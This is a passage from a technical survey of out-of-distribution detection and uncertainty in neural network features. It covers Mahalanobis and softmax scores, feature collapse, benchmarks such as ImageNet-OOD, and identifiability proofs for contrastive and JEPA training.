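Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, examined the bound itself with two other methods that compute uncertainty from features. The bound reduced collapse, though mostly because of the residual connections. It improved detection on simple data such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or microscope images of tissue.

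The bound also made the models less accurate on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. For example, models trained on ordinary MNIST digits became worse at classifying coloured ones. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the bound forces colour into the features even though it is irrelevant to identifying the digit. Better encoders helped more consistently. For one method, pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised the average detection AUROC from 0.817 to 0.902.

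### Reading uncertainty from earlier layers

Jimenez and Katzfuss leave the trained classifier unchanged and look for a layer where collapse has not yet happened. For each layer, they compute the share of the features' total variance that lies within classes,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{\text{within}})}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{\text{total}})}.$$

When the within-class share is near zero, all dogs have almost the same features, and the researchers take this as a warning that unfamiliar animals may have those features too. They also measure how accurately a layer's features classify images when each image is assigned to the class with the nearest average. They then select the most accurate layer with a within-class share above 0.2, compress its features, and fit a Gaussian to each class.

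In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, several intermediate layers met both conditions without spectral normalisation. Spectral normalisation mainly delayed the collapse until the final layer. The new method also works for networks without residual connections. It raised the AUROC of VGG-16, an older network of this kind, from 0.93 to 1.0 with digits as the familiar data and clothing as the unfamiliar data.

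This is still limited evidence that the method solves feature collapse. On the same test, ResNet-18 scored 0.99 with no remedy, with spectral normalisation and with the earlier layer, so the test was too easy to distinguish the three. Earlier layers may also retain more of the lighting and texture that later layers remove. A score based on them could detect a new object that the final features miss, but it could also change when a familiar object appears in unusual light.

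## Whether classifier features reveal inputs of an unknown kind

A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that separate cats from dogs. Much work on novelty detection relies on these same features to reveal animals and objects that the classifier has no label for.

The Mahalanobis score measures distance in feature space. For each class $c$, take the average $\mu_c$ of its training features, and let a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describe how features spread around their class averages. The score of an input with features $z$ is

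$$d(x) = \min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c),$$

and a large value suggests an unfamiliar input. If the directions are uncorrelated, $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides each squared displacement by the variance in that direction. A displacement of 10 along a direction with variance 100 then adds 1 to the score, while a displacement of 3 along one with variance 1 adds 9.

This amounts to fitting a Gaussian of the same shape to every class, but the features of many networks don't fit that description. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the lengths of feature vectors often vary far more than such Gaussians allow. In the affected networks, images with short vectors look familiar to the detector whatever they show, and plain single-colour images tend to have short vectors. The paper's remedy is to rescale every vector to length 1, which lowered the average false positive rate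 across 44 ImageNet classifiers from 42.5% to 34.9%. This rate is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

The other score is the maximum softmax probability,

$$\max_k\, p(y = k \mid x),$$

which is the usual confidence score. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

Li and colleagues argue that neither score measures whether an input is of an unknown kind. The Mahalanobis score measures how unusual the features are, and the softmax score measures the classifier's uncertainty about which known label to choose. An input of an unknown kind can have ordinary features and receive a known label with high confidence.

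### An oracle that has seen the unknown images

To find out how much of the error lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled features of familiar and unfamiliar images to tell the two apart. They then tested it on other images from the same two collections. The features came from two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD, iNaturalist and a collection of textures.

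The oracle has a large advantage over a real detector, which is never trained on labelled examples of the unknown. If even the oracle cannot fully separate the two groups, their features overlap, and no other score computed from those features can fully separate them. Li and colleagues therefore treat one minus the oracle's AUROC as an irreducible error, which was clearly above zero on the harder collections.

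The bound is only approximate, because the oracle is linear. The best possible score is the ratio of the two feature densities, and its logarithm is linear in $z$ if both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance. If the unfamiliar features instead formed a ring around the familiar ones, a linear oracle would do no better than guessing, even though distance from the centre would separate the groups perfectly. Li and colleagues therefore call the oracle a proxy for the best performance.

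A ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 reached 95% accuracy on those classes. When it was then shown dogs, their features lay almost entirely on top of the cats' features, an example of feature collapse in an ordinary classifier. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Overlap explains only part of the error. Even where the features contain the difference, the Mahalanobis score also adds up displacements in many unrelated directions. Li and colleagues measured the effect of these directions by applying principal component analysis to the familiar and unfamiliar features together and keeping the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed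 nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

But which directions are useful depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs significantly worse. Choosing the right directions therefore requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

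Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested the transfer problem on a larger scale, with 11 ImageNet networks and 6 architectures trained on CIFAR-100. They trained some detectors on half of an unfamiliar collection and tested them on the other half. They trained others on all the unfamiliar collections but one and tested them on the one left out. Their baseline, which is not fitted to any unfamiliar data, compares the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes. The table gives the average AUROC.

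| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 13 summary values | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| All features, linearly | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

With CIFAR-100, a linear detector trained on several kinds of unfamiliar images did worse on a new kind than one trained without any. With ImageNet, the first detector did slightly better, so some of what it learned carried over.

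The geometry is simple. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average familiar feature to the average feature of collection $t$, with lengths and angles measured as in the Mahalanobis score. A linear detector fitted to $t$ points along $\Delta_t$ and separates the two groups by $\|\Delta_t\|$. A detector fitted to the other collections points along their average displacement, at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$, and achieves only $\|\Delta_t\| \cos\theta_t$. The loss is

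$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1 - \cos\theta_t).$$

The cosine averaged 0.49 for the full ImageNet features, so a borrowed direction should keep about half of the separation. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses across 274 combinations of network and representation.

These results also affect how to interpret the oracle's error, which may understate how often a score that depended only on the objects would fail. Li and colleagues tested the oracle on the collections it had trained on, so it could use any difference between them, including photographic style.

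### Confidence in a label

The softmax score has a separate problem, because it can also be low for familiar images that are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, such as a desk with a laptop, a mug and a lamp, and human annotators have recorded which ones. Classifiers were much less certain about these images, as they should be. Li and colleagues tested how well confidence scores separated them from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, and the AUROC was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

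Classifiers also commonly mistake unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. On images of striped textures, every score tested performed about as well as guessing, because classifiers were as confident about stripes as about familiar objects. Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, the softmax score had an average false positive rate of 66.5%.

One of their examples is less convincing. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted over 95% of inputs from a dataset built on image captions. That dataset uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so only the style of the sentences is new. If BART still answers correctly, it should accept them.

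### More familiar data, or a few outliers

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty, often proposed as a better detection signal than plain confidence, does not measure novelty. As familiar data accumulate, the posterior over the model's parameters narrows to a point, so the mutual information $I(y;\theta \mid x)$, which measures epistemic uncertainty, goes to zero even for unfamiliar objects. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian final layer on ResNet-18 features, trained to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a model with no parameter uncertainty.

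The limiting argument holds only if the familiar data constrain every relevant parameter. In the earlier example of a feature $z = a\,m + b\,w$, where no training picture showed wings, even infinitely many pictures would not constrain $b$. A Bayesian model would keep its initial uncertainty about $b$, and its predictions for an airplane would stay uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty about new objects can therefore persist, depending on which parameters the familiar data leave unconstrained. The argument also doesn't apply to methods such as DDU that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a feature density, because that density does not shrink towards zero as data accumulate.

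Another reply is to show the classifier some unfamiliar images during training. Outlier exposure adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k \mid x')\right].$$

The second term is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all $K$ classes for an outlier $x'$. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, with small photographs of other objects as outliers. Detection improved for most collections of new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. The classifier also became less accurate on familiar objects, because training it to be uncertain about a broad range of images made it uncertain about images it should have recognised. Accuracy fell by more than 10% when familiar objects appeared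 in a changed style or with noise and blur.

A separate "unknown" class has similar limits. In another experiment, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the unknown class contained cups and skyscrapers. The classifier correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A small amount of tuning seems harmless. Lee and Kang used unfamiliar data only to set one constant in a distance-based score. Their choice carried over to other datasets with no measurable loss, though it also brought almost no gain.

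### Separating new objects from new styles

Most test collections differ from ImageNet in style as well as content. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a benchmark to isolate new content. They started from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the usual 1,000 classes come, so that the new images would have the same origin. They removed broader and narrower versions of the known classes, then spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand to exclude lookalikes such as violas, which annotators confuse with violins. The benchmark has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It contains no new animals or plants, because ImageNet-21K's categories for living things were too inconsistent.

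They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The first three columns of the table below give the AUROC for separating ImageNet-OOD from familiar classes, shown as ordinary photographs, artistic renditions or sketches. The last column gives the AUROC for separating correctly classified ordinary photographs from both misclassified ones and ImageNet-OOD images.

| Score | Photographs | Renditions | Sketches | Detecting errors |
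|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.464 | 0.869 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.378 | 0.307 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.369 | 0.263 | 0.550 |
| Largest unnormalised class score | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.410 | 0.841 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that familiar objects were usually rated as stranger than new ones. For example, a sketch of a dog would tend to be flagged as new before a photograph of an unknown machine. All nine scores had AUROCs below 0.5 on renditions and sketches, so none passed both the surface test and the novelty test.

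Newer methods also lost most of their apparent advantage. On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, the best one beat the softmax score by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, the same method was 0.3 points worse than the softmax score, and the best of the nine scores beat softmax by only 0.9 points.

Style can affect a detector's scores even when the network is untrained. With randomly initialised networks, the scores marked blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, while the result for ImageNet-OOD stayed near 0.5. Zooming in on a picture of an ostrich left a trained classifier 98% confident in the correct label. However, two newer detectors rated the picture as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images before the zoom and only about 61% afterwards.

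In medical images, sensitivity to surface changes can be useful. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained networks on skin images without rulers and tested them on images with rulers. With a ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis score detected the rulers with an AUROC of 0.769, against 0.493 for softmax confidence. By editing the rulers out, they found that a ruler could make the network more confident in its diagnosis. A hospital might well want to know about such images, even though the ruler is irrelevant to the disease. For breast ultrasound, however, softmax confidence identified wrong diagnoses better than the Mahalanobis score did (0.663 against 0.527). Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend applying both scores in turn, although this rejects more images.

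### What larger encoders add

If a classifier misses unfamiliar inputs because it never learned the relevant distinctions, an encoder with broader training should do better. Müller and Hein found this when they compared two versions of the same large convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2-L, using the normalised Mahalanobis score. The version trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes had a false positive rate of 36.2%, averaged over five unfamiliar collections, while the version pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a rate of 18.8%. On NINCO, a collection that people had checked for stray familiar objects, the rates were 43.0% and 18.4%. Accuracy on the familiar classes differed by only about two points, so the broader training mattered more for detection than for classification.

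Li and colleagues found the same trend among 54 networks, but the sharpest improvements on ImageNet-OOD came from networks trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the supposedly unknown classes. The encoder had already been trained on those objects, although the final classifier had not. This makes the benchmark easier than it appears. It also supports the explanation, because an encoder that has learned to recognise an object can separate it from others even after its label is removed from the task.

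Using a larger encoder doesn't remove the problem. Even with the largest one tested, a version of DINOv2, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%. The best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle at every encoder size, and choosing the right feature directions again closed much of the gap. Larger encoders therefore contain more of the necessary information, but whoever builds a detector still has to use it without knowing what kind of input to look for.

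### How far the critique reaches

The critique shows that a classifier trained on a few labels can't be relied on to notice inputs outside them, but such classifiers sometimes do. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) removed one class at a time from the training data of a document classifier, retrained the classifier and tested it on the missing class. The Mahalanobis score detected the four missing classes with AUROCs between 0.862 and 0.937. The features that separated the remaining types of document evidently helped detect the missing one too.

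Balachandran also traced one detector's failure to the benchmark. The detector, which is based on how features respond when parts of the network are switched off, had scored 0.326 on memos, far below chance. But the classifier had trained on memos, so the detector had correctly scored them as familiar. When the classifier was retrained without memos, the detector scored 0.911. The central finding of Li and colleagues still held in 19 corrected settings. A linear reader with access to the labels recovered the difference with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without the labels matched it.

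Experiments on narrow domains such as medical or satellite images suggest that general-purpose features escape the critique only for some kinds of novelty. In their work on domain feature collapse, Yang and colleagues measured distances to nearest neighbours in the features of a pretrained encoder that they left unchanged. The false positive rate was 0.9% for images from other domains and 79.7% for new classes within the domain. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on the domain's labels gave a better rate for new classes (61.8%) but a worse one for images from other domains (38.9%). They therefore use the unchanged encoder to check the domain and the classifier's features to check the class.

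*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) instead uses a pretrained encoder as a teacher while the classifier trains. This improved both kinds of detection on average, but the paper calls new classes within a single domain "largely unsolved". The teacher alone had a false positive rate of 81.21% on these classes.

Training without labels doesn't help either. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* held out a quarter of the classes in collections of facial expressions, cars and food. A classifier's softmax score detected the held-out classes with AUROCs of 0.708, 0.692 and 0.788. Distances in the feature space of a contrastive encoder, trained on the same images without labels, gave 0.520, 0.525 and 0.611. An encoder can do well at contrastive training by telling faces apart, even if its features capture little about their expressions.

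The same study also tried CLIPN, a detector built on an encoder trained with images and captions. Its best AUROCs were 0.811 for cars and 0.849 for food, without any training on those collections, but only 0.587 for facial expressions. The researchers looked for an explanation in the captions. Many named a car's make and model, whereas some pictures captioned "angry" showed no face but, for example, a clenched fist.

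## When a training objective recovers the real variables behind the data

A distance or density in feature space depends on how training happened to arrange the features. If the features were the real variables behind the data, such as the position of an object and the colour of the light, an uncertainty score computed from them would describe the world. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which training must produce such features, up to a rotation or some other simple change of coordinates.

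### Which comparisons survive a change of coordinates

Suppose a video model predicts where a ball will be in the next frame. Let $s$ be the real variables of that frame and $c$ the context, meaning whatever the earlier frames reveal. The entropy $H[s \mid c]$ measures how uncertain the ball's next position is. The model has only features, but if these are an invertible affine function of the real variables, $z = As + b$, then

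$$H[z \mid c] = H[s \mid c] + \log|\det A|.$$

The last term is the same for every context, so if the ball is harder to predict after a bounce than in free flight, the entropy in feature space is also higher after a bounce, even though nobody observes $s$.

For a curved invertible map $z = h(s)$ with Jacobian $J_h$, the shift depends on the context:

$$H[z \mid c] = H[s \mid c] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s \mid c)}\left[\log|\det J_h(s)|\right].$$

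If a model represents a single real variable $s$ as $h(s) = e^s$, the logarithm of the slope is $s$, so a prediction's entropy in feature space is its entropy in the real variable plus its mean. In the real variable, a Gaussian prediction with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 has $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats more entropy than one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. In feature space, the second prediction gains 3 nats and the first gains none, so the second has 2.31 nats more. The model would therefore assign more uncertainty to the prediction that is less uncertain about the real variable.

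An affine map can change which of two contexts has the larger total variance, but not which has the larger entropy. Suppose two real variables have variances 1 and 4 in one context, and 2 and 1 in another, for totals of 5 and 3. If $A$ stretches the first variable tenfold, the totals become 104 and 201, which reverses their order. The entropies keep their order because they depend on the products of the variances, which go from 4 and 2 to 400 and 200. A rotation also preserves distances and total variance, so a theorem that guarantees recovery up to a rotation supports more kinds of score than one that guarantees it up to an affine map.

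### Why unlabelled data alone are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data cannot determine the real variables without further assumptions. Given two or more independent real variables, there are infinitely many invertible maps $\hat{s} = h(s)$ such that $\hat{s}$ has exactly the same distribution as $s$, yet every new variable depends on every old one. Since

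$$x = g(s) = g(h^{-1}(\hat{s})),$$

both sets of variables explain the data equally well. An algorithm that receives only $x$ has no basis for choosing between them, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not help.

For example, let an object's size $s_1$ and hue $s_2$ be independent standard Gaussians. Then $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent standard Gaussians, and an encoder could recover these mixtures instead of size and hue.

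That change is a rotation, but a curved change can be just as hard to detect. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses a spiral that turns each point $s$ in a plane around the origin by an angle of $\pi\|s\|^2$. The spiral leaves a standard Gaussian distribution unchanged, but it can distort individual predictions. Suppose two equally certain predictions each have a tiny variance $\sigma^2$ in both directions, with one centred on the origin and the other at a distance of 2 from it. The spiral barely changes the first, but it shears the second by a factor of $2\pi \cdot 2^2 \approx 25$, which raises its total variance from $2\sigma^2$ to about $634\sigma^2$. A variance score would then rate the second prediction as over 300 times more uncertain, even though the features would still pass a check that they look Gaussian.

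Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They leave open the possibility of recovery, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. The positive results below mostly get this structure from pairs of related observations and an assumption about how the real variables differ within a pair.

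### Pairs of related observations

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that the contrastive loss InfoNCE can recover the real variables up to a rotation or reflection and a constant scale. There is no nuisance variable in their model. They assume that $s$ lies on a sphere and covers it evenly, that different $s$ give different observations, and that the partner $s'$ of a point $s$ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere:

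$$p(s' \mid s) \propto e^{\kappa\, s^\top s'}.$$

Let $h(s) = f(g(s))$ be the features as a function of the real variables. The proof has three steps:

1. As the number of negative examples grows without limit, the loss becomes, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between $p(s' \mid s)$ and a model distribution proportional to $e^{h(s)^\top h(s')/\tau}$.
2. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, which forces $h(s)^\top h(s') = \tau\kappa\, s^\top s'$ for every pair of points.
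3. A map that preserves all dot products up to a constant factor can only rotate, reflect and rescale the sphere.

They then rendered 250,000 images of an object with ten known variables, including its position, rotation and colour. A linear readout of the features explained 96.7% of the variance in these variables when the pairs and the shape of the feature space matched a version of the theorem for variables that fill a box. When the encoder had to place its features on a sphere, as is common in practice, the figure fell to 65.7%. With ordinary image augmentations instead of specially sampled pairs, it was 45.5%.

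A different theorem, by von Kügelgen and colleagues, applies to augmentations. They assume that the content is exactly the same in both views and that every style variable has some chance of changing. The encoder maximises the entropy of its features while keeping the two views' features equal. Features that depended on style would differ between views whenever that style changed, and features that omitted some content could have higher entropy if they included it. The features that best meet the objective are therefore an invertible function of the content alone.

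This theorem establishes which variables the features contain but not their coordinates, because the invertible function may be nonlinear. At every optimum in the proof, the features are spread evenly over a cube, so their density is the same for every input and can't be used to tell whether any content is rare.

Features that exclude style can still help to predict it when content influences style, just as features that contain only "cow" would help to predict grass. On synthetic data, the features explained nearly all of the variance in content ($R^2$ of 0.98 or more). For style, $R^2$ was 0.07 when content and style were independent and 0.80 when content influenced style.

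### Separating a random signal from random nuisance

Assuming that video frames share exactly the same content is a strong assumption. A ball may move partly at random between frames, and sensor noise also changes at random, so both make the next frame hard to predict. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) proves that an encoder can still distinguish the ball's motion from the noise.

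In their model, an observation is $x = g(s, n)$, where the signal $s$ depends on the context $c$. One encoder turns the observation into features $z$, and another turns the observed context, such as earlier frames, into $z_c$. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(z \mid z_c)\right] + H[z],$$

where $p_\theta$ is a learned prediction. The first term rewards features that are easy to predict, and the second rewards features that spread out, which prevents collapse. For a Gaussian prediction with a fixed spread, the first term is a squared error in feature space, as in a JEPA. Several common methods, including InfoNCE, approximately maximise an objective of this form but estimate the entropy differently.

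The same quantity equals

$$\mathcal{F} = I[z; z_c] - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid z_c)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid z_c)\big)\right],$$

where $q$ is the actual distribution of the features. The mutual information makes the encoder keep everything predictable about the signal, but it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The divergence term forces the features to follow a simple distribution around each prediction, and this determines the coordinates.

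The theorem needs five conditions:

- The nuisance is private to each observation: once $s$ is known, $n$ says nothing more about the context, or $n \perp c \mid s$.
- Both $p(s \mid c)$ and the learned prediction belong to an exponential family, a class of distributions that includes Gaussians.
- Training reaches the optimum, where the divergence is zero and $I[z; z_c] = I[s; c]$.
- Different contexts shift the prediction in every direction of the signal.
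- No part of the signal is redundant, in the sense of being a fixed affine function of the rest.

The conclusion is that $\tau_\star(s) = A\,\tau_z(z) + b$, where $\tau_\star$ and $\tau_z$ are the sufficient statistics of the two families, the functions of $s$ and $z$ through which the context affects their probabilities. For Gaussians with a fixed spread, these are just $s$ and $z$, so

$$s = Az + b.$$

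This equation holds with probability one, so each observation must determine its signal exactly. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the ambiguous penguin image, which would require recovering a full posterior.

### How the proof works

The first step shows that the features lose nothing that the context could predict. By the chain rule of mutual information and the privacy of the nuisance,

$$I[s;c] = I[z;z_c] + I[z;c \mid z_c] + I[s;c \mid z].$$

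At the optimum, the first term on the right equals the left side, so the other two add up to zero. Neither can be negative, so both are zero. Therefore $s$ provides no more information about the context once $z$ is known.

The second step compares a context $c_1$ with a reference context $c_0$. In $c_1$, the joint distribution of signal and features factors in two ways:

$$p(s \mid c_1)\,p(z \mid s) = p(z \mid c_1)\,p(s \mid z).$$

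Neither $p(z \mid s)$ nor $p(s \mid z)$ depends on the context. Dividing this equation by the same equation for $c_0$ cancels both:

$$\frac{p(z \mid c_1)}{p(z \mid c_0)} = \frac{p(s \mid c_1)}{p(s \mid c_0)}.$$

A random change in the signal affects these ratios, because some positions of the ball are more likely in one context than in another. A private nuisance does not affect them, so the objective can distinguish the two kinds of randomness.

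The third step takes logarithms. With one signal variable, and with variance 1 for both predictions, let the predicted means in the two contexts be $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the signal and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the features. The quadratic terms cancel, which leaves

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_0)\,s = (m_1 - m_0)\,z + \text{constant}.$$

If $\mu_1 \neq \mu_0$, then $s$ is an affine function of $z$. With several signal variables, each additional context gives another linear equation, and the condition on contexts guarantees enough equations to solve for every variable.

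The last step extends the result from the reference context to all others, which is possible because the same values of $s$ can occur in every context. It also shows that $A$ has full rank, since otherwise the signal would contain a redundant part. Mikulasch and Zenke used the proof language Lean to check every step after the first.

They also bound the error when training falls short of the optimum. Suppose $s$ has $d$ independent standard Gaussian variables, the context predicts a share $\rho^2$ of the variance of each, and the encoder has exactly $d$ features. If the objective is $\Delta$ nats below its maximum, some affine readout satisfies

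$$\mathbb{E}\|s - Az - b\|^2 \leq \frac{e^{2\Delta} - 1}{\rho^2}.$$

For five variables with a total variance of 5, the bound is only 0.27 when $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. With $\rho = 0.2$, it rises to 5.5, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the total variance.

### Recovery in simulations

The main simulation used sequences of five steps. At each step, the signal rotated and received fresh noise, keeping a correlation of 0.9 from step to step. A fixed random network combined the signal with 15 nuisance variables into a 100-dimensional observation. The encoder had as many features as signal variables. The table gives the $R^2$ of an affine readout for each way of estimating $H[z]$.

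| Entropy estimator | 5 signals | 10 signals | 15 signals | 20 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Log-determinant of the covariance | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Stein | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The theorem assumes the exact entropy is known, but a program has to estimate it from a batch. The kernel and nearest-neighbour methods estimate it from distances between samples, and they did much worse as the number of dimensions grew. The log-determinant is exact only for Gaussian features, which happened to suit these data. The Stein method estimates the gradient of the log density without assuming a Gaussian.

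Mikulasch and Zenke then used Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered scenes by von Kügelgen and colleagues in which an object's shape, position, rotation and colour vary, along with the lighting and background. In one setting, the second image of each pair had a similar environment (spotlight position, spotlight hue and background hue) to the first but a random object. In the other, the object's position, rotation and hue were similar and the environment was random. The encoder had ten features, enough to retain some information about the nuisance variables. For each setting, the table lists the worst-recovered signal variable and the best-recovered nuisance variable.

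| Entropy estimator | Environment: worst signal | Environment: best nuisance | Object: worst signal | Object: best nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Log-determinant | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Stein | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

The Stein method recovered the signal most consistently but also kept a lot of nuisance information. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only that some readout of the features equals the signal. A corollary adds that, for Gaussians with a fixed spread, the rest of the feature space is independent of the signal and the context. In that case, the remaining nuisance information would add the same constant to the entropy of every prediction, but it could still dominate an ordinary distance between two images.

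A third experiment used video of a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with random colours, lighting and camera positions. A linear readout from 16 features recovered the robot's position variables with an $R^2$ of 0.85 using the Stein method and 0.58 using kernel density. When the researchers sampled many possible futures from the model, the futures spread out over time, as they should, but more widely than those of the true simulator. Mikulasch and Zenke suggest that the model's uncertainty also included nuisance factors and the effects of imperfect learning, in which case the spread did not reflect uncertainty about the robot alone.

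### When the uncertainty itself varies

The fixed-spread Gaussian theorem is of limited use for an uncertainty score because it assumes that $p(s \mid c)$ has the same covariance, and therefore the same entropy, in every context. The affine map preserves the ranking of predictions by uncertainty, but all the predictions are tied. The sphere theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues has the same limitation because $\kappa$ is constant. The recovered coordinates are still useful for other scores, such as a density over the signal, but neither theorem covers cases where uncertainty changes with context, such as a ball that becomes less predictable after a bounce.

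Another corollary by Mikulasch and Zenke shows that individual variables can be recovered if the predictions are Gaussian and the variables are independent, with variances that change enough between contexts. The sufficient statistics are then the signal variables $s$ and their squares, and by the theorem both are affine functions of the features $z$ and their squares. If a signal variable mixed two features, its square would contain their product, which the affine form does not allow, so each signal variable must be a shifted and rescaled copy of a single feature. This is stronger than affine recovery, and it lets a user rank predictions by their uncertainty about one variable at a time.

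In the matching simulation, the variance of the next step ranged from about 0.07 to 0.52 depending on the current state, and the model had to predict this variance. Only the Stein method recovered the individual variables, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. The other three methods did not recover the signal even up to an affine map, with $R^2$ values of 0.15 to 0.57. The log-determinant method had the lowest value, 0.15, although it was nearly perfect when the variance was fixed.

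### Gaussian variables and LeJEPA

Klindt and colleagues ask when LeJEPA, the JEPA with a Gaussian penalty on its features, recovers the real variables. In their model, $s$ is a standard Gaussian with $n$ independent variables and its partner is

$$s' = \rho s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

with fresh Gaussian noise $\eta$. They assume that the penalty has fully succeeded, which Das and Chaudhari's tests call into question. LeJEPA then minimises

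$$\mathbb{E}\|h(s') - h(s)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s) \sim N(0, I).$$

The proof splits each feature into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using the Hermite polynomials. If these parts make up shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \ldots$ of the feature's variance, the correlation between the two views is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots \leq \rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear feature has an expected squared difference of $2(1 - 0.9) = 0.2$ between views, while a purely quadratic one has $2(1 - 0.81) = 0.38$. Any nonlinear component therefore raises the loss, so the optimum is $h(s) = Qs$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. This rules out the spiral, which keeps the features Gaussian but pulls nearby points apart.

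In simulations with 2 to 1,024 variables, LeJEPA's penalty always gave an $R^2$ above 0.999. InfoNCE, with one fixed setting for all sizes, fell to 0.72 at 1,024 variables. The researchers also tested the Gaussian assumption on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian, $R^2$ reached 0.95. When they took the angles from the recorded movements of a trained controller, it never exceeded 0.50. The recorded movements violated several assumptions at once, so the experiment can't show which violation caused the lower $R^2$.

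Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse: if the real variables are independent, keep the same distribution from view to view and change by additive noise, linear recovery is guaranteed only when they are Gaussian. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) show that the special role of Gaussians depends on the shape of the space in which the variables lie. A viewing direction lies on a sphere, and two joint angles lie on a torus, because each angle wraps around after a full turn. The proof of linear recovery extends to such spaces if the coordinates of $s$ change more slowly between views than any nonlinear function of them, and if training pushes the features towards the true distribution of $s$. Variables spread evenly over a sphere meet these conditions. The bound for approximate recovery is tighter for them than for Gaussian variables, though this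 advantage disappears as the number of dimensions grows.

Their experiments combined three kinds of real variables with three target distributions. The table gives the $R^2$ for recovering the real variables linearly from the features.

| Real variables | Gaussian target | Sphere target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian position | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Direction on a sphere | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
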